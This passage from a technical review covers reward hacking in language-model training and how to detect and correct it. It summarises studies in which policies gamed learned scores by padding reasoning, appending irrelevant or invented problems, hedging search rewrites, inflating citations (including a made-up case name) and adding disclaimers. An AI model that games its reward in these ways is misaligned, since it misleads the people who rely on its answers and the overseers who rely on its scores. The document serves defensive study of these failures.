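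Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a filter against padding on larger models and four tasks. Their probe detects padding, which is reasoning that continues after the model could already have given the right answer. To label the training data, they stopped the model after each step, made it answer at once, and counted every step after the first correct answer as padding. During reinforcement learning, the probe scored each attempt using a frozen copy of the original model, and attempts with too high an average padding score had no effect on the update. A checker supplied the reward for the rest.

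On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of attempts that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. The policy might only have learned to evade the probe, so Parekh and Goyal also had GPT-4.1 judge the attempts without seeing the probe scores. It rated 49% of attempts free of such padding after ordinary training and 73% after training with the filter. They also tried a plain penalty on length, which produced the shortest attempts but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, suggesting that shorter reasoning can still contain a lot of padding.

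The results were mixed. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0% on GSM8K and stayed at 62.4% on MMLU-Redux, a set of general knowledge questions. On LiveCodeBench, the final model solved 18.3% of the 131 test problems, compared with 21.4% after ordinary training, a difference of four problems. Parekh and Goyal also report a higher LiveCodeBench figure, but it is the peak during training, which is weaker evidence than the final test.

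All of these designs need a checker that can tell whether an answer is correct, and most teams want a quality score because they don't have one. A judge model or a second learned score could replace the checker in the formulas, but then a wrong answer that both the replacement and the quality score rate highly would no longer be held to a reward of 0.1.

### How far the Countdown result applies

The Countdown project is a student report on one small model, one task and one training algorithm. There were only two reward runs, and the collapse appeared in both, but Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat them with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The particular shortcut may be specific to this task.

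Another reason for caution is that Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded the encoder from the policy each round. A fixed encoder might have worked better. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to avoid harmful answers and found that a fixed direction on a frozen copy of the initial policy led to less harmful answers than continuously updated probes did, at equal usefulness.

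Training on a fitted probe can work. Prasad and colleagues used frozen-encoder probes this way to reduce false claims. Whether a particular claim is false is a narrower question than whether a whole answer is good, so it may leave less room for shortcuts.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training turned the probe direction from a sign of correctness into one of its causes inside the model. Their evidence is the 8.3-point difference between the probe direction and a random one, mentioned in the first section, which is weak because it comes from only 97 partly written attempts. If the samples are independent, the standard error is about 5.8 points, so the difference is about 1.4 standard errors.

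Adding the probe direction gave 25.3% accuracy, hardly more than the 23.7% without it. Adding a random direction lowered accuracy to 17.0%, which accounts for most of the difference between the two directions. In a second test on the same model at the same strength, a random direction gave 25.8%. The two random results differ by 8.8 percentage points, more than the 8.3-point difference between the probe and random directions in the first test. A team can ignore the causal claim when choosing a design, because the collapse in accuracy does not depend on it.

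### Training on stable rank

Tang and Yang (2025), in *SR-GRPO*, trained models on a different score computed from hidden states and reported gains. Their score, stable rank, needs no labels and has no fitted direction. They put the last-layer hidden states of the answer's tokens into a matrix H, with one row per token, and compute

SR(H) = ‖H‖_F² / ‖H‖₂² = Σ σ_i² / σ₁²

The σ_i are the singular values of H, which measure how strongly its rows extend along perpendicular directions, and σ₁ is the largest. The stable rank is 1 if all the hidden states lie along one line and 3 if they spread equally along three perpendicular directions. Singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of (4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5.

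Stable rank is a fair measure of quality on ordinary answers. With Qwen3-8B, it identified the better answer in 84.0% of the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in 76.0%. Tang and Yang suggest that good text needs a rich representation that spreads over many dimensions. That can't be the whole explanation, because effective rank, which also measures how evenly the singular values are spread, was only 54.5% accurate.

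They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with stable rank as the reward, computed on a frozen copy of the starting model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average score on four mathematics tests rose from 28.0% to 32.4%, and the average on two tests of science and general knowledge rose from 33.3% to 34.5%.

Most of the average gain in mathematics comes from four problems. The score on AIME (30 problems) rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, or three more problems solved, and the score on AMC23 (40 problems) rose from 35.0% to 37.5%, or one more. Because the average weights each test equally, these four problems account for about 3.1 points of the 4.4-point average gain. The rise on MATH500, from 48.0% to 52.4%, is more reliable because that test has 500 problems.

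Tang and Yang also used stable rank for best-of-N selection on five of the same six tests, leaving out AIME. This allows a rare direct comparison between selecting answers by a score and training on the same score. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tests.

| Model | One answer, no training | Random choice from 16 | Highest stable rank of 16 | One answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
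| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 35.0% | 36.3% | 41.0% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.1% | 57.8% | 60.7% | 59.8% |

Selection did better with both models, though only slightly with the second. It also needs 16 answers to every question, while the trained model needs one. Part of the second model's gain after training has little to do with stable rank. Its OlympiadBench score rose from 43.6% to 58.5%, but choosing at random from the untrained model's sampled answers gave 55.1%. The 43.6% came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and may suit that model badly.

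Several differences could explain why this training did not collapse. The encoder was frozen. Across RewardBench, stable rank correlated negatively with the number of tokens (−0.29) and with the frequency of connecting phrases such as "first" and "moreover" (−0.20), so padding answers or adding such phrases would probably not have raised it. The optimisation also seems to have been milder than in Countdown, because Tang and Yang updated only small added matrices, used a tenth of the learning rate and gave the KL penalty at least ten times the weight.

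No experiment separates these explanations, so the result does not show that geometric scores are safer than fitted directions. Tang and Yang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in the same way on the scores of a conventional reward model, a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters. The mathematics average fell from 28.0% to 27.3%, and the science and general knowledge average fell from 33.3% to 31.4%. These drops are far smaller than the Countdown collapse, which suggests that the gentle training settings mattered.

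### Similarity to a reference answer

When a team has a good answer to each training question, it can reward the policy for coming close to that answer in embedding space. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, did this for Tibetan–Chinese translation and for writing Tibetan headlines. A frozen encoder embeds the policy's output y and the reference y\*, and the similarity is

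s = cos(e(y), e(y\*))

The reward is zero for a similarity s up to a threshold τ and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) above it. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a similarity of 0.7 gives a reward of 0.4.

With embeddings of length one, the cosine is the dot product e(y\*) · e(y). The reference embedding then replaces w in the quality score, giving each question its own direction. The main advantage is that at least one good answer, the reference itself, has the maximum score of 1, whereas nobody knows what text would score highest along a general quality direction.

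The encoder had learned to give Tibetan and Chinese sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings, so the policy could still earn a high reward by mixing the two languages. Zhang and colleagues added a rule that checks which scripts appear in the output and gives a separate reward for consistent language. Without the rule, the policy often mixed the languages. The researchers could predict this weakness from how the encoder was trained, and a simple program could detect it.

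Training on the reward improved the policy, Qwen3-4B. In translation, average similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.72. BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences overlap with the reference and was not part of the reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave better translations, with similarity of 0.83 and BLEU of 0.60. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the fine-tuned model's translations won 59.2% of comparisons and the reward-trained model's won 33.5%.

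For headlines, where many different answers can be good, the judge preferred the reward-trained model in 51.2% of comparisons and the fine-tuned one in 35.1%. The reward-trained translation model also kept more of its Chinese ability, averaging 47.0 on a reading test compared with 41.8 for the fine-tuned one.

These results show that an embedding score can be a useful reward, but not that it would remain useful under strong optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning reached a higher similarity without using similarity as a reward, so the policy was not close to the highest score it could reach.

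### A rule for choosing

Selection should be the default because it leaves the policy unchanged, the team can switch it off at any time, and the features that the score relies on keep their usual connection with quality. The team should fit the direction to the policy's own answers, use the score to select the best of 4 and the best of 16 answers to fresh questions, and have people or a checker grade the chosen answers. If selecting from 16 gives no better results than selecting from 4, the team should use 4. The results with Eurus-7B are a reason to run this test even when a scorer has done well elsewhere.

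If an exact checker exists, the team should train on it. The quality score is worth adding only as a filter or a multiplier, and only for something the checker does not measure, such as padding. In the Countdown experiments, neither design clearly improved accuracy over the checker alone, so a team that cares only about correctness has little reason to add the score.

If there are reference answers but no checker, supervised fine-tuning is the first thing to try. Similarity to the reference is a reasonable reward when good answers can differ widely in wording, as good headlines can.

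A team with neither a checker nor references should train on the score alone only if selection is too expensive. This can happen in a service with many users, because best-of-16 selection requires generating 16 answers for every request, while training is a one-time expense. Before training starts, the score should have passed the tests with edited answers, and the encoder should be a frozen copy. The run should be short, with a low learning rate and regular checkpoints of the policy.

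The team also needs independent grades for a sample of new answers throughout the run, because in Countdown the score kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The team should go back to the last version saved before the grades fell and compare it with best-of-4 selection from the original policy. If the trained policy is no better, the team can keep the original one and generate the extra answers that selection requires.

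## Detecting exploitation during and after training

The independent grades a team collects during training should cover the policy's new answers, because an audit set fixed before training contains no examples of behaviour the policy learns later.

### What to do at each checkpoint

Before training, the team sets aside several hundred prompts and stores the original policy's answers to them. It uses these to check for exploitation at regular intervals during training.

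1. Sample new answers to the same prompts, with the temperature and length limit that users will get, and save a copy of the policy.
2. Score the answers, and have people or a checker grade them without seeing the scores. Plot both results against the training step.
3. Count words, hedges, stock phrases, headings and repeated sentences, and record how many answers reach the length limit.
4. Read the twenty highest-scoring answers and twenty random ones.
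5. Score the answers again with a direction fitted to other data, and with another encoder.

For best-of-N selection, the procedure is the same with N in place of the training step.

Evaluators should compare checkpoints on the same prompts because differences in difficulty can hide the effect of training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions. A language model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question. When the researchers pooled all questions and checkpoints, answers that met more of the rubric seemed to contain no more false claims than others, or even fewer. But hard questions led to both lower rubric scores and more errors. When the researchers compared answers to the same question at different checkpoints, the ones that met more of the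 rubric tended to contain more false claims.

### Plotting the score against an independent measure

In one run by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored medical answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during training. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, used the same rubrics to score answers to 300 test questions. The training score was highest at the end of the run, so tracking it alone would not have revealed that performance on two other measures had declined. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy's score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, started falling earlier, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then dropping to 0.277 by step 450.

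An average score can keep rising while a growing share of each new gain is false. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at the criteria the scorer credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models reject. It rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

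An embedding score has no separate criteria to count, but a team can still measure how often a higher score comes with a better answer. It takes the prompts whose scores rose since the last checkpoint and asks graders to choose between the old and new answers without knowing which is which. If they choose the new answer only half the time, the latest rise in the score has brought no visible improvement.

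Comparing the quality score with an independent measure can reveal shortcuts nobody thought to look for, but it misses harms that the independent measure doesn't cover. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem won't detect padding.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose graders compare each new answer with the original policy's answer to the same prompt. If the two policies are equally good, the new one should win 50% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect a fall to a win rate p is

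n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (0.5 − p)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For p = 0.45 this is

n = (0.980 + 0.418)² / 0.0025 ≈ 780

Detecting a fall to 40% takes only about 190 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, a team would detect a fall to 45% only about 15% of the time, so finding no significant difference in a small sample is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

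The calculation assumes one comparison per prompt and a winner each time. If graders call 30% of the pairs a tie, the team needs about 1,100 pairs to get 780 with a winner. The calculation also assumes a direct comparison between the two policies. If the team instead measures each policy's win rate against a third model, both rates are uncertain, and detecting a difference between 50% and 45% takes about 1,570 comparisons for each policy.

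Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed, though the chance is somewhat lower for successive checkpoints because their tests are not fully independent. A sensible plan is to grade about 100 answers at each checkpoint, which is enough to detect a collapse, and save the full 780 comparisons for the version the team intends to release. If that version fails, the team should repeat the comparisons with an earlier one on fresh prompts.

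### Counting changes in the text

A team can count words and phrases in every answer because counting needs no graders. In the Countdown experiment, a count of stock phrases was enough to show how the policy had changed.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a formula that rewarded citations, legal terms and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. They tested the model on 320 questions before and after training.

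| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave a verdict in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave a verdict | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell by 0.43 while the citations and legal terms multiplied. Most answers no longer contained a verdict, so the model may not have become worse at law. The prompt asked for the verdict at the end, and generation stopped at 256 tokens. The formula rewarded length well beyond that point, and the average answer in the second half of training was 250 tokens long, so the limit probably cut off the verdict in many answers.

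Sahoo and Shenk could not rule out that the model had also learned to avoid committing itself. Testing it with a higher limit would help settle this, but they left that for later work. The 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, so it doesn't show that the model's legal ability survived. They also did only one training run. A monitor should record missing answers separately from wrong ones, since the two need different remedies.

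On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through training. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, so an alarm based on distance from the original policy would probably not have gone off.

Length counts also revealed a shortcut in a working product. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries for a short-video platform, using the last video the user watched as context. The scorer was the platform's own relevance model, which uses text and images to rate how well a video matches a query. A rewrite earned a high reward if it led the scorer to rate the videos users clicked on as more relevant than the ones they ignored.

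During a pilot, the rewritten queries grew longer week by week while every reward measure improved. The policy had learned to hedge by adding clauses that named several things the user might want. In an invented example, "jaguar" becomes "jaguar animal, or jaguar car review, or jaguar football highlights". The relevance model slightly favoured queries that shared words with a video. The clicked videos covered more intents than the ignored ones, so the extra words raised the clicked videos' scores more.

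The length limit hid part of the problem. The relevance model read only the first 30 tokens of a rewrite, as in the product, so running into the limit didn't lower a rewrite's score. Average length is a poor signal near a limit because it has little room to rise. In one later training run without any correction for length, 82% of the rewrites ran into the 30-token limit, although the average length was 27.6 tokens. It is therefore worth plotting the share of answers that reach the limit as well as the average length.

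Wen and colleagues now require each week's new model to pass two sets of checks. Three reward measures must improve, and four other measures must stay within set bounds: average length, the share of rewrites that reach the length limit, and two statistics on how confidently the model chooses its words. Over five months, 16 of 20 models passed, and three of the four rejected models failed the bounds checks. These three failures are weaker evidence for the checks than the pilot is. They don't prove that the models had found shortcuts, since the reward measures were flat and the problem did not return the following week.

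A list of phrases written before training will miss habits that the policy develops during training. A team can find these by comparing how often each short word sequence appears in the new answers and in the original ones, then reading the sequences that have increased most. The comparison should cover the whole batch, because a policy can repeat a phrase across many answers while using it only once in each. In a batch of 84 answers from Sahoo and Shenk's trained model, the case name "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. Their automatic check for plausible citations accepted this and every other case name they extracted, because the check looked only at the form of the name.

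Counts also can't show whether the added text is useful. Doubling the number of caveats may be an improvement if the original policy was overconfident.

### Reading the highest-scoring answers

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, report a shortcut that would not have shown up in an accuracy curve. They trained a small model on GSM8K to give correct, varied answers. In the version that went wrong, a checker rewarded the right final answer, and an embedding score rewarded variety. They computed the embedding score by embedding a group of answers to the same question and taking the determinant of their similarity matrix, which is larger when the embeddings point in more different directions.

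The policy learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one example, a correct answer about gold and silver coins continues with a multiple-choice problem about powers of 5. The extra text moved the embeddings apart without putting the correct answer at risk.

Chen and colleagues tried to stop this by multiplying the variety score by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the question and the answer, so that unrelated text would earn little. The policy switched to loosely related filler. In one example, the model was asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to in five days. It correctly answered five hours, then invented a second problem about walking Bobby's dog and solved it.

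Anyone who reads either answer sees the problem at once. Chen and colleagues show one example of each kind and do not say how common either kind was. They also report that the problem did not occur when a reward model scored the whole answer, because the filler could then lower the reward.

The highest-scoring answers are the best place to look for shortcuts, but they don't show how common a shortcut is, so the team should also read random answers. A random sample of twenty has a 36% chance of missing a shortcut that appears in 5% of answers. Readers can also miss errors that only a specialist would notice, such as an invented citation with a plausible name.

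### Scoring the answers again with a second scorer

A second scorer is useful if its errors differ from those of the first. The two scores will usually be correlated on ordinary answers, so a rise in the first predicts a rise in the second. Suppose their correlation is 0.7 on the original policy's answers. If the first score then rises by 2 standard deviations during training, a straight line fitted to the original answers predicts a rise of 1.4 standard deviations in the second. A rise of only 0.3 would suggest that most of the gain came from changes that don't raise the second score.

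If the second score rises by 1.4, the answers may be better, or both scorers may have the same bias. Two quality directions fitted to data in which good answers were longer can both reward length, even if they use different encoders. Changing the encoder mainly removes errors that come from how one network represents text. To remove errors in the labels, the team needs data from other labellers, preferably on other kinds of answers.

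Mahmoud and colleagues give an example of a shared bias. In another medical run, GPT-OSS-120B was the scorer, and its scores stayed close to the panel's throughout training. When the three panel models judged with the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original policy's on 78.4% of prompts.

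The answers had grown from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Without the rubrics, the panel models gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding material. The largest gain of any category was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share of criteria that answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

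HealthBench did not reveal the problem either, so a team using it as an independent measure would have seen steady progress. The trained policy scored higher on it than the original, 0.308 against 0.212. But when the panel models rated answers to the same kind of questions without the rubrics, they scored the trained policy slightly lower overall, at 4.41 against 4.64. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer contains.

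The comparison without rubrics is also slanted, because the models were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. People did not judge these pairs, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share some failings with the scorers it was checking. The reversal still shows that using three different models gives little protection when all of them apply the same flawed standard.

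Sahoo and Shenk made a similar mistake with their warning score. They built it from citations, legal terms and length, the same three features that the training formula rewarded. In practice it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so it no longer separated good answers from bad ones.

A team can check whether the two scorers share a bias by running the edited answers from before training through the second scorer. If padding or extra headings raise both scores, agreement between the scorers is weak evidence of quality in answers that have become longer or more structured.

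### Signals from inside the policy

Grading is slow, so it would help to have a warning that a program could compute from the policy itself. Mahmoud and colleagues tested one such signal. They put the rubric for each question into the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and computed the average log-probability per token that the policy gave those answers with the rubric and without it. The signal is

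gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is usually negative because the policy was given the rubric when it generated the answers. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write in the same way without the rubric.

In each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score across checkpoints was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate strongly, so the turning points are better evidence. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training score peaked at or near the end. Two further runs with larger policies gave similar results. Six runs are too few to estimate how often the signal would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

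The signal also misses the same problems as the panel. In the run with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the gap kept closing until the end, although the panel models preferred the original policy when they judged without the rubrics. A quality direction also has no rubric to put in the prompt. A team could write a short description of a good answer to use instead, but this is untested.

Hidden states are another possible source of warnings. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden states of a policy as it processed answers that people had preferred or rejected. Two answers with the same label had more similar hidden states on average than two with different labels, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Answers with similar hidden states also received similar scores from a reward model. Their method, R2M, uses this information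 to keep a reward model up to date as the policy changes.

These average differences between pairs do not give a detection rate. If hidden states closely follow the reward model's scores, a good answer and an exploitative one with equally high scores may also have similar hidden states. Testing this kind of alarm requires many high-scoring answers that graders have sorted into good and bad. With only eight bad answers, an alarm could catch all of them and still have a true detection rate as low as 69%.

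A team can also check whether training keeps changing the policy's weights in the same direction, by subtracting the weights at each checkpoint from those at the next and measuring the cosine similarity between successive changes. High similarity might occur when the policy is strengthening a single habit, but it could also occur when the policy is steadily learning a useful skill. None of the four training cases above tested this signal, so they provide no detection rate for it.

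If the policy and the scorer share an encoder, one check on the weights has a clear meaning. The team scores the original policy's stored answers again with the updated encoder, and any change in their scores comes from the encoder alone. The team can also split the rise in the score into two parts:

total rise = (new answers, old encoder − old answers, old encoder) + (new answers, new encoder − new answers, old encoder)

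Suppose the old answers average 0.40 with the old encoder, and the new answers average 0.50 with the old encoder and 0.75 with the new one. Only 0.10 of the total rise of 0.35 comes from changes in the text, and those changes may still exploit a shortcut. The other 0.25 comes from the change of encoder and is no evidence of better answers.

### When longer answers may really be better

Answer length alone doesn't show whether a policy has improved. A reader who asks for the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres may be glad to learn that pasta takes longer to cook there, but probably doesn't need a paragraph on the water cycle. Both additions lengthen the answer and could raise the score.

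A length-matched comparison tests whether the policy has improved in some way other than writing more. The team selects prompts for which the old and new answers differ in length by less than, say, 10%, and has graders compare those pairs. Alternatively, it can use all the pairs and fit a logistic regression:

P(new answer wins) = σ(a + c × ln(new length / old length))

The logarithm is zero when the two answers are equally long, so σ(a) estimates the new policy's win rate at equal length. If the new policy wins 58% of all comparisons but a is −0.2, its estimated win rate at equal length is 45%, and its lead comes from its longer answers.

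Matching old and new answers by length only works if their lengths overlap. When the average answer has nearly tripled in length, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, few pairs will match, and those that do may be unusual. The team can then prompt the original policy to write longer answers and compare those with the new ones.

Matching for length gives no credit for a useful addition such as the sentence about pasta, as with matched training pairs. The team should therefore also test the added text directly.

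1. Take a random sample of the new answers and mark the text under suspicion, such as a closing paragraph, a set of caveats or a group of headings.
2. Delete it and leave the rest of the answer unchanged, apart from any repairs needed to keep it readable.
3. Score both versions.
4. Ask graders which version serves the reader better, without telling them which is the original. Allow them to answer that there is no difference.

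| | Graders prefer the full answer | Graders see no difference or prefer the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion lowers the score | A real improvement that the score rewards | A shortcut |
| Deletion leaves the score the same or raises it | Useful text that the score does not reward | Unneeded text that did not cause the rise in the score |

In Chen and colleagues' example, a reader who wanted to know about Bobby's breaks would lose nothing if the team deleted everything after the answer of five hours. Caveats need more care, because a grader who doesn't know the subject may mistake a necessary warning for padding. The team should also include some pairs in which the deleted sentence is essential. Graders who don't prefer the full answer in those pairs are not reading closely enough for the team to rely on their other judgements.

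Sometimes the added text is partly useful and partly harmful. In the medical run, answers that met more of the rubric contained more claims and more false ones, but the share that were false hardly changed, so the longer answers probably gave readers more correct information as well as more errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false claim can do, so graders need to know what the reader will use the answer for.

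## Correcting the score and checking that the correction worked

A team that has found a shortcut can correct the score by subtracting a penalty for the shortcut, refitting the direction on better-balanced pairs, removing a direction from w, or lowering the scores of answers unlike the training data. Any of these corrections can look successful on a test set and still make the optimised policy worse, so the team should also optimise the corrected score on a small scale and examine the answers.

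### Subtracting a penalty

The mildest correction leaves w alone and subtracts a multiple of something a program can count:

corrected score = score − c × length

Regressing the score on length gives a value for c. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Zeyu Huang et al., 2025) uses a more flexible version, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) retested this correction on five reward models with best-of-N selection.

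On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and for three of them this correlation was larger in size than the original one. On GSM8K, all five models gave higher rewards to longer answers after the correction, and for the four strongest this tendency was greater than before.

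The effect on the selected answers was mixed. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate rose in two cases and fell in two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

An invented example shows how a correction can remove a correlation overall and strengthen it within each question.

| Question | Length in words | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
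| A | 200 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 300 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 400 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Within each question, 100 extra words raise the score by 0.1. But question B has longer answers and lower scores, so a single regression line through all four answers falls by 0.1 per 100 words. Subtracting that line adds 0.1 per 100 words to every score. The correlation between length and score across the four answers is now zero, but within each question 100 extra words now raise the score by 0.2.

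An optimiser chooses among answers to the same question, so the regression should also compare answers within each question. Lamparth and colleagues do this by subtracting each question's average score and average length before fitting. In the example, this gives the right value, c = 0.1 per 100 words.

Even this value may be too high if longer answers score higher partly because they are better, so a team can instead estimate c from pairs of answers that graders rated equally good.

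### Refitting on balanced pairs

A penalty requires a feature that a program can measure, while refitting w requires only examples, such as the Hard pairs from the second section.

Lamparth and colleagues describe *RRM* (2025), a method that creates extra pairs without new labels. It combines a question with an answer written for a different question and marks that answer as worse. An off-topic answer loses however long or polished it is, so length and polish don't predict the label in these pairs. The method probably does little against on-topic padding, because the on-topic answer always wins, padded or not.

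Refitting works best with many pairs. With only ten or twenty examples of a shortcut, it may mostly fit noise.

### Removing directions from the score

Liu and colleagues tested an editing method, HARVE, on their benchmark of flawed answers. It works with very few examples, changes only w, and needs no further training.

1. For each type of flaw, take matched pairs of a sound and a flawed answer. Keep only the pairs that fooled the scorer, meaning that the flawed answer scored higher.
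2. In each of these pairs, subtract the sound answer's embedding from the flawed answer's. Average the differences and scale the result to length one. This is the flaw's direction, v.
3. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of all the chosen flaws. Put them in the columns of a matrix U and compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P gives its projection, the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the flaw directions.
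4. Subtract a multiple of the projection from w:

w_new = w − αPw

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Because Pv = v for every flaw direction, the score's weight on v becomes

w_new · v = (1 − α)(w · v)

With α = 1, moving an embedding along v no longer changes the score, and with α above 1, it lowers the score.

As an invented example, suppose the vectors have two entries, correctness and formality, and w is (0.8, 0.6). In two pairs that were scored in the wrong order, subtracting the sound answer from the flawed one gives (−0.3, 0.9) and (−0.5, 0.7). The flawed answers are less correct but more formal, and they score higher by 0.30 and 0.02. The average difference is (−0.4, 0.8), which gives v = (−0.447, 0.894) when scaled to unit length. Then w · v is 0.179, and the projection Pw is 0.179 times v, or (−0.08, 0.16).

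| | w | Flawed answer's lead, first pair | Flawed answer's lead, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| α = 1 | (0.88, 0.44) | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| α = 1.25 | (0.90, 0.40) | 0.09 | −0.17 |

With α = 1, the average lead is zero, but the scorer still gets the first pair wrong. Correcting that pair would take an α of about 1.8. But at α = 1.25, formality already adds a third less to the score than it did before the edit, even in answers where it helps the reader.

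Liu and colleagues edited eight reward models. For each one, they chose the three or four types of flaw on which it did worst and used about 20 training pairs per type. On average, the model had ranked nine of the 20 pairs wrongly, and in a few cases only three.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on all 157 of their training pairs mixed with 785 ordinary preference pairs. The table shows the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, averaged over the eight models.

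| | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited with HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flaws | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other flaws in their benchmark | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Hard pairs in RM-Bench | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

By these averages, HARVE gains 24.0 points on targeted flaws and 5.3 points on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues report average gains of 21.1 and 2.4 points, which don't match their results for the individual models.

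The gain on targeted flaws is large and appears in all eight models, but the RM-Bench gain is less certain. RM-Mistral-7B gained 20.7 points on RM-Bench, while the other seven models gained an average of 3.1. Liu and colleagues also took RM-Bench into account when choosing α for each model, so it is not an independent test.

Accuracy fell in some categories. On untargeted flaws, it fell for three of the eight models, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, although the paper's text describes an improvement for all eight. Two models lost 4.7 points on pairs in which polished writing hides an error. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on RM-Bench's chat pairs but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics, and the smallest Skywork model fell from 44.2% to 37.1% on code.

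The comparison with fine-tuning doesn't show that HARVE beats refitting w, because the fine-tuning changed the encoder and kept the reward head fixed. A team with a frozen encoder would change the head instead, so it should try both HARVE and refitting w on the same pairs.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether removing general style would be enough. They estimated a style direction from the difference between the longest and shortest quarters of the sound answers. Removing it lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by an average of 0.8 points, and by 15.4 points for one model. In the same test, removing the full flaw directions raised accuracy by 16.7 points. Removing only a length direction may therefore not improve accuracy.

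No edited score was used to select answers or train a policy. This matters because α was set between 1.10 and 2.50 for every model, so the edited scores penalise the flaw directions instead of ignoring them. If the flawed answers had dropped justified caveats, a policy trained on the edited score might score higher by adding caveats everywhere.

A related method has some support from tests that used selection. Fein and colleagues, whose tests for bias appear in the fourth section, use linear probes to find the direction of a bias and subtract its contribution from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues retested this correction on five reward models with best-of-N selection. It still improved the selected answers with four of them, although quality fell in at least one setting. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they found this failure in their own method.

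### Discounting unfamiliar answers

The corrections so far require the team to know the shortcut. A different approach lowers the score of any answer that looks unusual, on the grounds that the score is least reliable there. Yu and colleagues call this caution and use it for best-of-N selection:

cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the hidden state that the reward model computes partway through its layers. It trains on answers that the policy wrote to ordinary training questions and needs no labels. It reproduces the hidden states of similar answers well and those of unfamiliar answers badly, so its prediction error, the squared difference between its output and the real hidden state, measures how unusual an answer is.

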